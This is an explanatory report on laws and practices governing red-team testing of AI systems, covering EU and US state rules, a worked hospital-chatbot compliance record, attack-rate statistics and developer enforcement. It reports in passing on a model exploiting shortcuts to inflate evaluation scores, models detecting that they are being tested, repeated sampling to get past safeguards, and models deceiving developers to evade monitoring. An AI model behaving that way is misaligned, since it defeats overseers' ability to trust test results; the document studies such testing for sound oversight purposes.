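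The duty also covers only dangers such as large cyberattacks and weapons, so it doesn't oblige the model's developer to check whether a hospital's chatbot leaks bookings. A chatbot that only books appointments probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act either. In the EU, the hospital's duty to test would come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations, where appropriate, to regularly test the measures that keep personal data secure.

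### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more specific than Article 55. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

Developers that sign must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and run lighter tests throughout its life. They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. They must also test their safeguards against jailbreaks and further training meant to remove those safeguards. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

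The developer must then also have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate security, and they must agree to protect confidential information if they need to see it. In return, the developer provides access, information, time and computing power. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

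There are two ways to do without external evaluators. One is for the developer to show that the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which is usually one of its own older models. The new model must:

- create no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- score no higher than the older one on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from trivial differences;
- have no other known feature likely to raise the risk materially.

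A company could use this exception for a smaller, cheaper version of a model it already sells. It would struggle to use it for a new flagship, which is meant to score higher. One weakness is that the reference can be any model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, even one that had no outside testing, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

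The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it can't appoint any, it may release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception is harder to police. Few organisations can test for, say, biological weapons risks, so a developer may search in good faith and find no evaluator. The search may also fail because the developer offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept. A developer starting from scratch should allow about eight weeks, four for the call for evaluators and four for the tests, so a company in a hurry to release may not mind if nobody responds.

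After release, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, with the protection from retaliation described earlier. It must publish its criteria for selecting them and must not train its models on their tests without permission. These duties do not apply if the model qualifies as similarly safe.

Developers report their results to the AI Office before release. The report must state what access the external evaluators had and whether their findings influenced the decision to go ahead. Developers must keep their records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

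The public sees less, because the EU's Code of Practice requires a published summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer can therefore argue that a particular model doesn't call for one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still calls the published summaries a significant improvement, since several companies had released no safety framework and many left safety tests out of their model documentation.

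The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore compares the Code's terms with the practices of five American developers and three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

### Accuracy and security duties for high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency patients. Its requirements apply to the finished system and its purpose, even if the model inside is small. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance before putting it on the market. Under Article 15, the system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose and able to resist attack.

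The article lists several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. It doesn't use the term "red teaming", but a supplier would find it hard to show that its triage tool resists hostile inputs without sending it some. The supplier must keep test reports in its technical file and tell customers what levels of accuracy and security it tested for.

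Most providers can assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems, and AI in certain regulated products such as many medical devices, need an outside body to assess them. That body checks whether the product meets the law's requirements, but does not necessarily attack it as part of the assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay did not cover Article 55. If a hospital buys a triage tool in early 2027, the developer of the underlying model may therefore have a legal duty to test it by attacking it, while the company selling the tool does not yet have such a duty under the AI Act.

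### California and New York: publish what you do

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't order developers to run any particular test. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and its safeguards. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

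In other words, the developer sets its own testing duty. If it promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model and allows only one week, it has broken the law. But it can probably rely mainly on its own staff if it says so in the framework, because the statute requires it to describe its approach to outside testing but sets no minimum amount.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, even if none did. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, so a company with $400 million in revenue could train an equally powerful model without publishing its test results.

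To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may redact what it publishes. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Two definitions in the law make testing easier. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let outside testers in before its transparency report is ready. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can be a reportable incident, but not when it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Without this second exception, a developer would have to report its own successful experiments, which might discourage it from running them.

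Models that a company uses but never releases get less public scrutiny. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses inside companies. California already requires this in part. The developer's framework must cover internal use, and the developer must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't check them.

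The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's framework and transparency report requirements as identical to California's. However, the wording differs slightly because New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so a vague paragraph about outside testing would be riskier there than in California.

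New York's law also creates an office to administer it, with power to write rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could require more information about tests without another statute. Neither state requires an audit. New York's bill originally did, but the requirement was removed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop.

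### Illinois: an auditor every year

Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start a year later, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's requirements for a framework and transparency report. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with them. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to comply.

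The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Auditors must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists.

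The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. That is a real change, but the audit concerns compliance with the Act. An auditor can find that a company skipped a promised test, but the law doesn't require the auditor to query the model or judge whether the test was any good. If a company commits to easy tests in its framework, an honest auditor might have to report full compliance.

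There also may not be enough auditors by 2028. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argues that there is no standard method, no accredited class of auditors and no agreement on what counts as evidence. The association's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but Kalkar and colleagues, who favour independent assessment, agree that accreditation is lacking. The delay until 2028 gives the profession about 18 months from the law's signing. Demand from companies that need an audit may create more auditors than waiting would.

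Other states may copy Illinois. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* mentions a memo in which a Pennsylvania legislator promises audits, but there was no bill text as of August.

### Connecticut protects the people who test

The section on frontier developers in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) deals with whistleblowers, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also explains. It does not require developers to test, publish results or admit an auditor, although the law often appears on lists of frontier AI statutes.

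Since 1 October 2026, a frontier developer may not have a policy or contract that allows retaliation against employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks and report a serious danger. By 1 January 2027, large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who sees managers ignore an alarming test result could use this channel, but an outside evaluator probably couldn't, because the protection covers employees.

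The same Act requires state officials to draw up a plan for a regulatory sandbox and make recommendations by January 2028, but it doesn't open a sandbox itself.

### The federal tests are voluntary

The federal government invites developers to take part in testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test, before wider public release, whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework by the deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun.

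It is unclear which companies have joined the framework, who runs the tests and what developers hand over. CAISI is the most likely tester because it already has agreements with developers. If the framework resembles those agreements, developers will provide models before release, perhaps with some safeguards switched off. It is also unclear whether any company has finished a test under the framework since August, or whether the public would hear about a bad result.

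The federal government sometimes intervenes more directly. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to a model, but it left the company free to decline a test of how dangerous that model was.

Congress may change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. They would leave stricter state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audits.

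These proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on access by putting government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

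A developer can also satisfy Illinois's law by following a federal law that the state has designated. The federal law must require equivalent audits and incident reports, so a voluntary hacking test wouldn't be enough.

### Should outside access be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring developers to let others test their systems is that a developer who can refuse an outside tester can also choose a lenient one, or give a strict one as little time as METR had at OpenAI.

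Competition makes this worse. A developer that gives evaluators eight weeks before release may lose customers to a rival that gives evaluators no time. If every company has to allow the same minimum, a careful developer no longer risks losing customers this way.

A developer that must admit an examiner may still be able to choose who it is. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, and under the EU Code they appoint their own evaluators. The limits on payments and financial interests help, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. A duty to admit examiners prevents developers from choosing lenient ones only if someone else chooses, as when the AI Office appoints experts to evaluate a model.

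Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that they are faster than legislation. The White House finished its framework about two months after ordering it, while Illinois's first audits are more than a year away and the EU has already postponed its high-risk duties. Statutes can also set numerical thresholds that go out of date. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether definitions such as the 10^26 threshold still make sense, but it can only recommend changes.

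A company may cooperate more fully with testers it invites than with testers the law requires it to admit. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, initially allows twice the time that the EU Code suggests. If the law required the testing, the same company might provide only what the law lists and refer all other requests to its lawyers. Outside testing also burdens the company. Charnock and colleagues warn that it takes up the time of staff who may have little experience of protecting sensitive access, and that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

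Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think the benefits may outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies often invite assessments that no law requires. These invitations show that outside testing can be worthwhile for a developer, but developers may still allow less of it than the public needs. A more thorough test can delay a release, which costs the developer money, and many of the people the test protects are not the developer's customers.

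The contrast between METR's two reviews suggests that voluntary access can be very good or very limited, depending on the company and the timing. A legal minimum would improve the worst cases and still let companies offer more. The law could set requirements for what developers are most tempted to skimp on, such as the evaluators' independence, their time with the model and their freedom to report what access they had. Regulators could leave test methods to guidance, which they can revise when models change.

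## How do test results become evidence of compliance?

Compliance evidence consists of records that let someone else check whether an organisation has met a stated requirement. A law can require a hospital or a developer to test its AI system, but hostile test messages and the system's replies don't show whether the organisation has met that requirement. A governance specialist usually produces the evidence by connecting each requirement to the measures the organisation took and to what testers found.

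### From a requirement to a record

Data protection law requires the hospital to keep patients' records secure. That duty is too general to test, so the hospital's specialist turns it into a statement that a test could disprove: no patient can use the chatbot to see or change another patient's booking.

The specialist then identifies the control, which is the measure meant to meet the requirement. At first it is just a line in the chatbot's instructions telling it to discuss only the logged-in patient's bookings. The researcher tests this control on the copy with invented patients. The finding is that the chatbot reveals someone else's booking in 4 of 200 conversations.

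Severity depends on how much harm the flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it. The specialist rates the 2% leak rate as high severity because an attacker can keep trying, and a leaked booking could tell a violent former partner where a patient will be next Tuesday. Some testing software rates severity automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that grades each finding by how fully the model complied and what the attacker wanted. The platform also links each finding to the full conversation and tags it with categories from published security frameworks. The tags help people sort findings, but they don't show that the hospital has met a legal duty.

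The hospital could try to fix the leak by rewording the instruction. It would do better to change the booking system to return only the logged-in patient's records, so that preventing the leak doesn't depend on what the chatbot requests.

The retest has to show that the leak is fixed and that patients can still make bookings, since a chatbot that refused every request would not leak anything either. The researcher wants to run 300 conversations for the retest. The original scope allowed 400 in total and ended on 19 March, so the hospital and the developer both have to extend their authorisation.

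Some risk will remain. A person with authority over the service, not the tester or the specialist, decides in writing whether to accept it and for how long. The completed line of the record might read as follows, with its columns shown as rows to fit the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Keep patient records secure: no patient can use the chatbot to see or change another patient's booking |
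| Original control | Written instruction to the chatbot |
| Pass mark, fixed 1 March 2027 | No leaks; any retest needs at least 300 conversations, with messages written beforehand |
| Test | 12 March 2027; 200 conversations on the test copy; model version, instructions and settings attached |
| Finding | 4 leaks in 200 conversations (2%) |
| Severity | High: could reveal where a patient will be; needs no special skill |
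| Repair | 24 March 2027; booking system now returns only the logged-in patient's records |
| Retest | 5–8 April 2027; no leaks in 300 conversations; ordinary bookings still work |
| Remaining risk | Leak rate of up to about 1% for messages like those tested; accepted by the medical director, 12 April 2027 |
| Expiry | 12 October 2027, or any earlier change to the model, instructions, tools or booking system |
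| Tester and evidence | Outside researcher on a fixed fee; full logs, message list and scoring program kept with this record |

### What 300 clean attempts can show

The 1% in the record is calculated by assuming that each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% if *p* is 1%. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 failures less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit. When every attempt fails, they can approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the minimum number of attempts, all failing, needed to exclude a 1% rate.

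The clean run is also good evidence that the repair worked. If the leak rate were still 2%, the researcher would have had only a 0.2% chance of seeing no leaks in 300 conversations.

An upper limit of 1% still leaves a high risk from repeated attempts. At a 1% rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Someone with a grudge could type 100 messages in an afternoon. To keep that person's chance of success below 5%, the hospital would need a leak rate of about 0.05% or less, which would take roughly 5,840 attempts without a leak to show.

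Nobody will type 5,840 messages by hand, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the retest alone. An engineer can read the code that now restricts the booking system and check it with ordinary software tests. The findings are probably better evidence than the conversations, and the specialist should file both together.

Published reports sometimes give only the success rate per attempt, which can hide how vulnerable a system is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both how often a single attempt by an automated attack tool worked and whether any attempt worked in a given scenario. For cyberattacks, influence operations and several other subjects, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

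### Why real attacks break the arithmetic

An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Kaur would count a hundred messages as a single trial if the tester based each one on the result of the one before. If the hospital's researcher improvises all 300 messages, the 1% limit no longer applies. The pass mark therefore requires messages written beforehand. The researcher should also improvise attacks, but report them together as one campaign.

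One campaign can still be strong evidence if it breaks bad systems much more often than good ones. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of leaky chatbots and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a particular chatbot, the odds that the chatbot is leaky fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign would instead break 85% of the safe ones, the same result would lower the odds by only a third.

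To estimate the first of those percentages, Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. The hospital can use the unrepaired chatbot. If the researcher's campaign can't extract a booking from the old version, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the flaw is fixed. Kaur says laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks work on them.

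Repeating prompts in different words teaches the hospital less than the total number of attempts suggests. Suppose the 300 messages are 30 ideas, each phrased in ten ways. If one phrasing fails, the other nine probably will too. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of phrasings per idea and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With *m* = 10 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but it is far more accurate than ignoring the repetition.

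An average success rate can also hide one very reliable attack. A 1% rate might mean that every message works one time in a hundred, or that one message in a hundred works every time. In the second case, if someone finds that message and posts it online, everyone who reads it has an attack that works.

Sending the same request repeatedly can itself be an attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 160 supposedly harmful requests were each sent 50 times to an old Llama 2 model, without any jailbreak and with a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. An earlier study reported 31% for the same model with one try per request. The two studies used different judges, but the extra tries probably explain most of the gap. A hospital comparing two suppliers'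 success rates therefore needs to know how many tries per request each rate is based on.

Finally, the rate may change after the test if the developer replaces the model, or if someone relaxes a filter, connects a tool or edits the instructions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically once an important assumption stops being true. The hospital's record has such a rule, but it works only if the developer tells the hospital about changes. The hospital should ask for this notice in its contract.

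### What makes a result useful to someone else

Another hospital, an auditor or a regulator can use the record only if they know exactly what the researcher tested. The hospital's scope statement comes with the model version, instructions and tools, but readers also need to know which safeguards were on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state which safeguards were active in each test. For full marks, they must also describe how hard testers tried to bypass those safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for developers to disclose whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether they left out other tests they ran. Without these disclosures, the hospital could test five versions of its chatbot and report only the one that happened to pass.

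The pass mark has to be set before the test for much the same reason. A hospital that sets it after seeing 2 leaks in 300 conversations will be tempted to call a 0.7% leak rate acceptable.

There is no obvious threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so Kaur derives one from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and begins with even odds that the system is unsafe. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.5%, it would need 915 attempts without harm. To distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%, it would need 92,097. The ratio of 100 is a value judgement, but stating it at least lets other people challenge it.

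Published results are probably hardest to compare in how they were scored. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated scoring methods to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The first model looked weaker under one method and the second looked weaker under another, although a human annotator found little difference between the models.

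Some of the methods measured different things. The simplest counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even an obvious joke. Another flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, so the human labels aren't definitive either. They also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

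Judges can also be wrong about the test questions themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had classed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case. They also show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still bias a comparison between them. In their example, both systems fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports failure rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

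The hospital has an easier job because a program can search each reply for the invented patients' names and appointment times, and anyone who reruns it on the logs will get the same count. A second person should read a sample in case the chatbot revealed a booking in other words. Scoring whether the chatbot's advice about medicines was dangerous would be much harder, and the hospital would need a pharmacist to write the criteria.

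The testers' instructions belong in the record too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the kind of risk named in the instructions affected results about as much as the choice of model did. If the hospital told its researcher to look only for leaked bookings, the clean retest provides no evidence about the system's medical advice.

Readers also need to know how much effort the testers made. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which AISI, the UK institute, raised the limit on how much text a model could process tenfold. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit, so a result from the lower limit would have understated what the model could do. For the hospital, effort means the number of conversations, the hours spent and the researcher's experience with this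 kind of attack.

The tester's independence affects how far readers can trust the rest of the record. The record should show who chose the tester, who paid them, whether the fee depended on the result and whether the tester may publish. Logs that let a sceptical reader repeat the scoring also help.

### How much do published reports disclose?

Published reports often leave out several of these details. *Audit Cards* (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on what they disclosed, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports consistently gave some information on what the evaluation covered (average 1.25) and on procedures (1.15). Only seven described the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time. None stated when its results would expire. The scores measure disclosure, so a well-run test would score low if its report left out details.

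Kaur's preliminary review of the numbers in nine public documents from AI developers found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. No document gave enough information to correct for related prompts.

One of Kaur's examples is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. The report recorded harmful responses to 4 of the prompts, or about 1.2%, but didn't give the total number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful reply.

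Neither review fully measures how well developers document adversarial testing. *Audit Cards* covers evaluations in general, and Kaur's sample is small and includes old models. Reports on the newest models may be better. Still, testers already had most of the missing information, so developers could have published much of it with little effort.

### What the guides ask for

The hospital's specialist could consult several guides, although most are for people who assess advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, published one on third-party assessment in 2025. In July 2026, public bodies from nine countries and the EU completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a future standard,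 and ISO/IEC 42001 is an existing international standard for how organisations manage AI.

| Guide | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Use outside assessors to confirm the developer's tests, try different methods or add missing expertise | Auditing and regulatory compliance |
| Brundage and colleagues | State one of four assurance levels and the conditions under which the findings hold | A firm rule on which companies need which level |
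| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Define what the test measures, keep versions, settings and logs, and check automated scoring against human judgement | Red-team testing and the interpretation of results |
| OpenAI | State the claim, the tested system, the budget and the checks for misleading scores | How to evaluate whether a model has bad intentions |
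| NIST | Agree on terms and derive tests from the organisation's objectives | Specific test methods |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risks, choose controls, audit them internally and correct failures | A pass mark for any particular system |

The Forum's three purposes are easy to confuse. If a second researcher reruns the hospital's 300 messages and gets the same count, that confirms the first result but doesn't show that a different attack would fail. Showing that requires a tester who is free to choose other methods. A pharmacist who joins the hospital's own team adds expertise but no independent check. The Forum notes that even an exact rerun can be difficult, because models vary and developers may not be able to share the original set-up. Its members are the companies being assessed, and it describes their current practices without setting standards for them.

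The four assurance levels indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. They are separate from the three levels of model access that Charnock and colleagues proposed. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and largely rely on the company's statements about what they can't see. They could detect a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but not a gap between the company's paperwork and its practice. At AAL-2, they spend months, interview staff, rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that customers get the model they examined. They could detect selective reporting of favourable results, but might miss deliberate concealment.

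Auditors at AAL-3 would stay for years and could examine anything. AAL-4 would add inspections and tamper-evident records, so that even a company determined to cheat would probably fail. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated very roughly that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A hospital couldn't pay for any of these audits, but when a supplier says its model "passed an audit", the hospital can ask at what level.

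The international network's document has the most practical advice on running a test. For example, it recommends that evaluators refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise they may be measuring how well they tuned the prompts. It also recommends agreeing on the experiments before collecting data. Much of this advice would improve an adversarial test, although the network excluded such tests from the document's scope. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists related work by members, including a Canadian paper that favours openness about methods, except for details that would help attackers.

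OpenAI's playbook separates three claims that are often confused: that a model has an ability, that its safeguards resist an attack, and that one model outperforms another. Each needs a different set-up. A comparison needs identical conditions, while a test of safeguards needs the best attack a realistic opponent could mount. OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for false successes. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 after reviewers removed cases where the model had exploited a shortcut. OpenAI has a stake in how evaluators test its models, and it asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own product. Using Codex is reasonable for measuring what customers can do, but evaluators should choose the other set-ups themselves.

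NIST's outline distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. The repaired booking system might meet its specification and still stop parents from managing their children's appointments. As of NIST's update of 30 July 2026, this standard was still only an outline. In August, NIST published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. The comment period ended on 6 October.

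An outside body can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a hospital could hold one while its chatbot leaked bookings. The hospital would then have to show that it had a process for finding and dealing with the leak.

None of the six guides specifies whether a 1% upper limit is good enough for patients' bookings, how many hours of attack are enough, how long the result stays valid, or who is qualified to judge. Some of these standards can't be universal, because a leaked booking and a leaked weapon recipe call for different limits, but a sector could set its own. For instance, a health regulator could publish a minimum retest for hospital chatbots that handle patient records.

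### Can a test ever prove safety?

A common objection to this record-keeping is that testing can reveal flaws but never prove that a system has none. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software around 1970. It applies even more to a chatbot, which accepts any sentence a person can write and may answer the same one differently the next time. Managers may also mistakenly take a neat record as proof that the system is secure.

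The objection is correct about proof, but compliance rarely requires proof of perfect safety. A test can show that a claim is false, as the four leaks did for the hospital's first control. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts found one attack pattern that got harmful hacking material from GPT-5.5 across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. This showed that those safeguards did not stop every expert.

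A test can also put a limit on a stated risk, as the 300 conversations did. The hospital can report that a named version of the chatbot leaked nothing in 300 conversations, and that the leak rate for similar messages is probably below 1%. These findings don't justify calling the chatbot secure, but a regulator can check them and decide whether they are enough.

The qualifier "for similar messages" matters because test prompts may not resemble the messages a system receives in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts differed clearly from ordinary use. The comparison included no collection of real attacks, so it doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble them. Models may also detect that they are being tested. In one experiment on GPT-5.5, Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 52% of samples,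 although the model still answered correctly. A test copy full of invented patients could also reveal to a model that it is being tested.

The reply to the objection mostly fails for very rare harms. If a model causes a particular harm once in 10,000 responses, a test with 520 prompts has a 95% chance of missing it. If the rate is once in 100,000, even a test with 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. A rate that low could still matter if the model had a billion users and the harm were help with a biological weapon. In such cases, Kaur wants developers to admit that clean results from a test of any affordable size can't certify safety, and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

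## Who enforces these rules, and with what penalties?

Developers and bounty platforms enforce most of the rules for testers, often with software that acts before a person has looked at the case. Regulators enforce the rules for developers, more slowly but sometimes with very large fines. If a tester and a developer disagree, usually nobody independent decides between them unless one of them goes to court.

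### From a flag to a lawsuit

Developers normally begin enforcement with software that looks for signs of misuse and may block a single request or flag the whole account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company can revoke access for seven days to API models it rates as high-risk for hacking. A tester who wants access back sooner has to contact support.

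The restriction can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. If an organisation doesn't attach a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation. With identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the hospital's booking chatbot ran on one of these models without identifiers, the researcher's authorised test could stop every patient from using it.

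Developers also send warnings. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists trying to bypass safety filters as a common reason. A warning doesn't suspend the account, but further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations, among other reasons. It bases warnings to API customers on activity across their whole account, so one team's testing can count against another team in the same company.

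OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal, and their own staff decide. OpenAI asks for account details and an explanation of how the person was using the service. Anthropic's users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Neither company promises an answer by a particular date. A tester should attach the written authorisation and scope to the appeal. Testers should also keep their logs outside the account from the start, because Anthropic may limit what a banned user can export.

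The developer can also end a business customer's contract or sue. A good-faith tester is much more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit, because closing the account is easy and usually stops the testing.

### Why filters stop authorised testers

A letter from the system's owner distinguishes an authorised tester from an attacker, but a filter has no access to it. Pasting the letter into the conversation doesn't help much, because an attacker could paste a forged one.

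Even a very accurate filter would flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 users are attackers, and its filter catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 99 attackers and 999 innocent users, so about nine in ten flagged users would be innocent. Improving the filter until it rarely flagged ordinary users would help authorised testers little, because their messages would still look like an attacker's.

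PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's filters had blocked security researchers, including Tim Becker, who was trying to resume work on exploits. Once something in a conversation triggered a filter, the filter could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again.

The verification programmes for security professionals give the developer some of the missing information, but approved members are still sometimes blocked. OpenAI says this can happen when a request seems offensive or too ambiguous, and Anthropic warns its members to expect some refusals of permitted work. A filter can't determine from a tester's identity whether the owner of a given server agreed to the test. OpenAI advises organisations that run security agents to check each proposed action against the approved scope. This is a better check because it uses the document that defines the permission.

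Making filters more lenient also carries risks. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit over a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system had flagged and deactivated his account in August 2025. The woman's lawyers said a judge did in less than one business day what OpenAI had refused to do for months.

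### Who was banned, and who got back in

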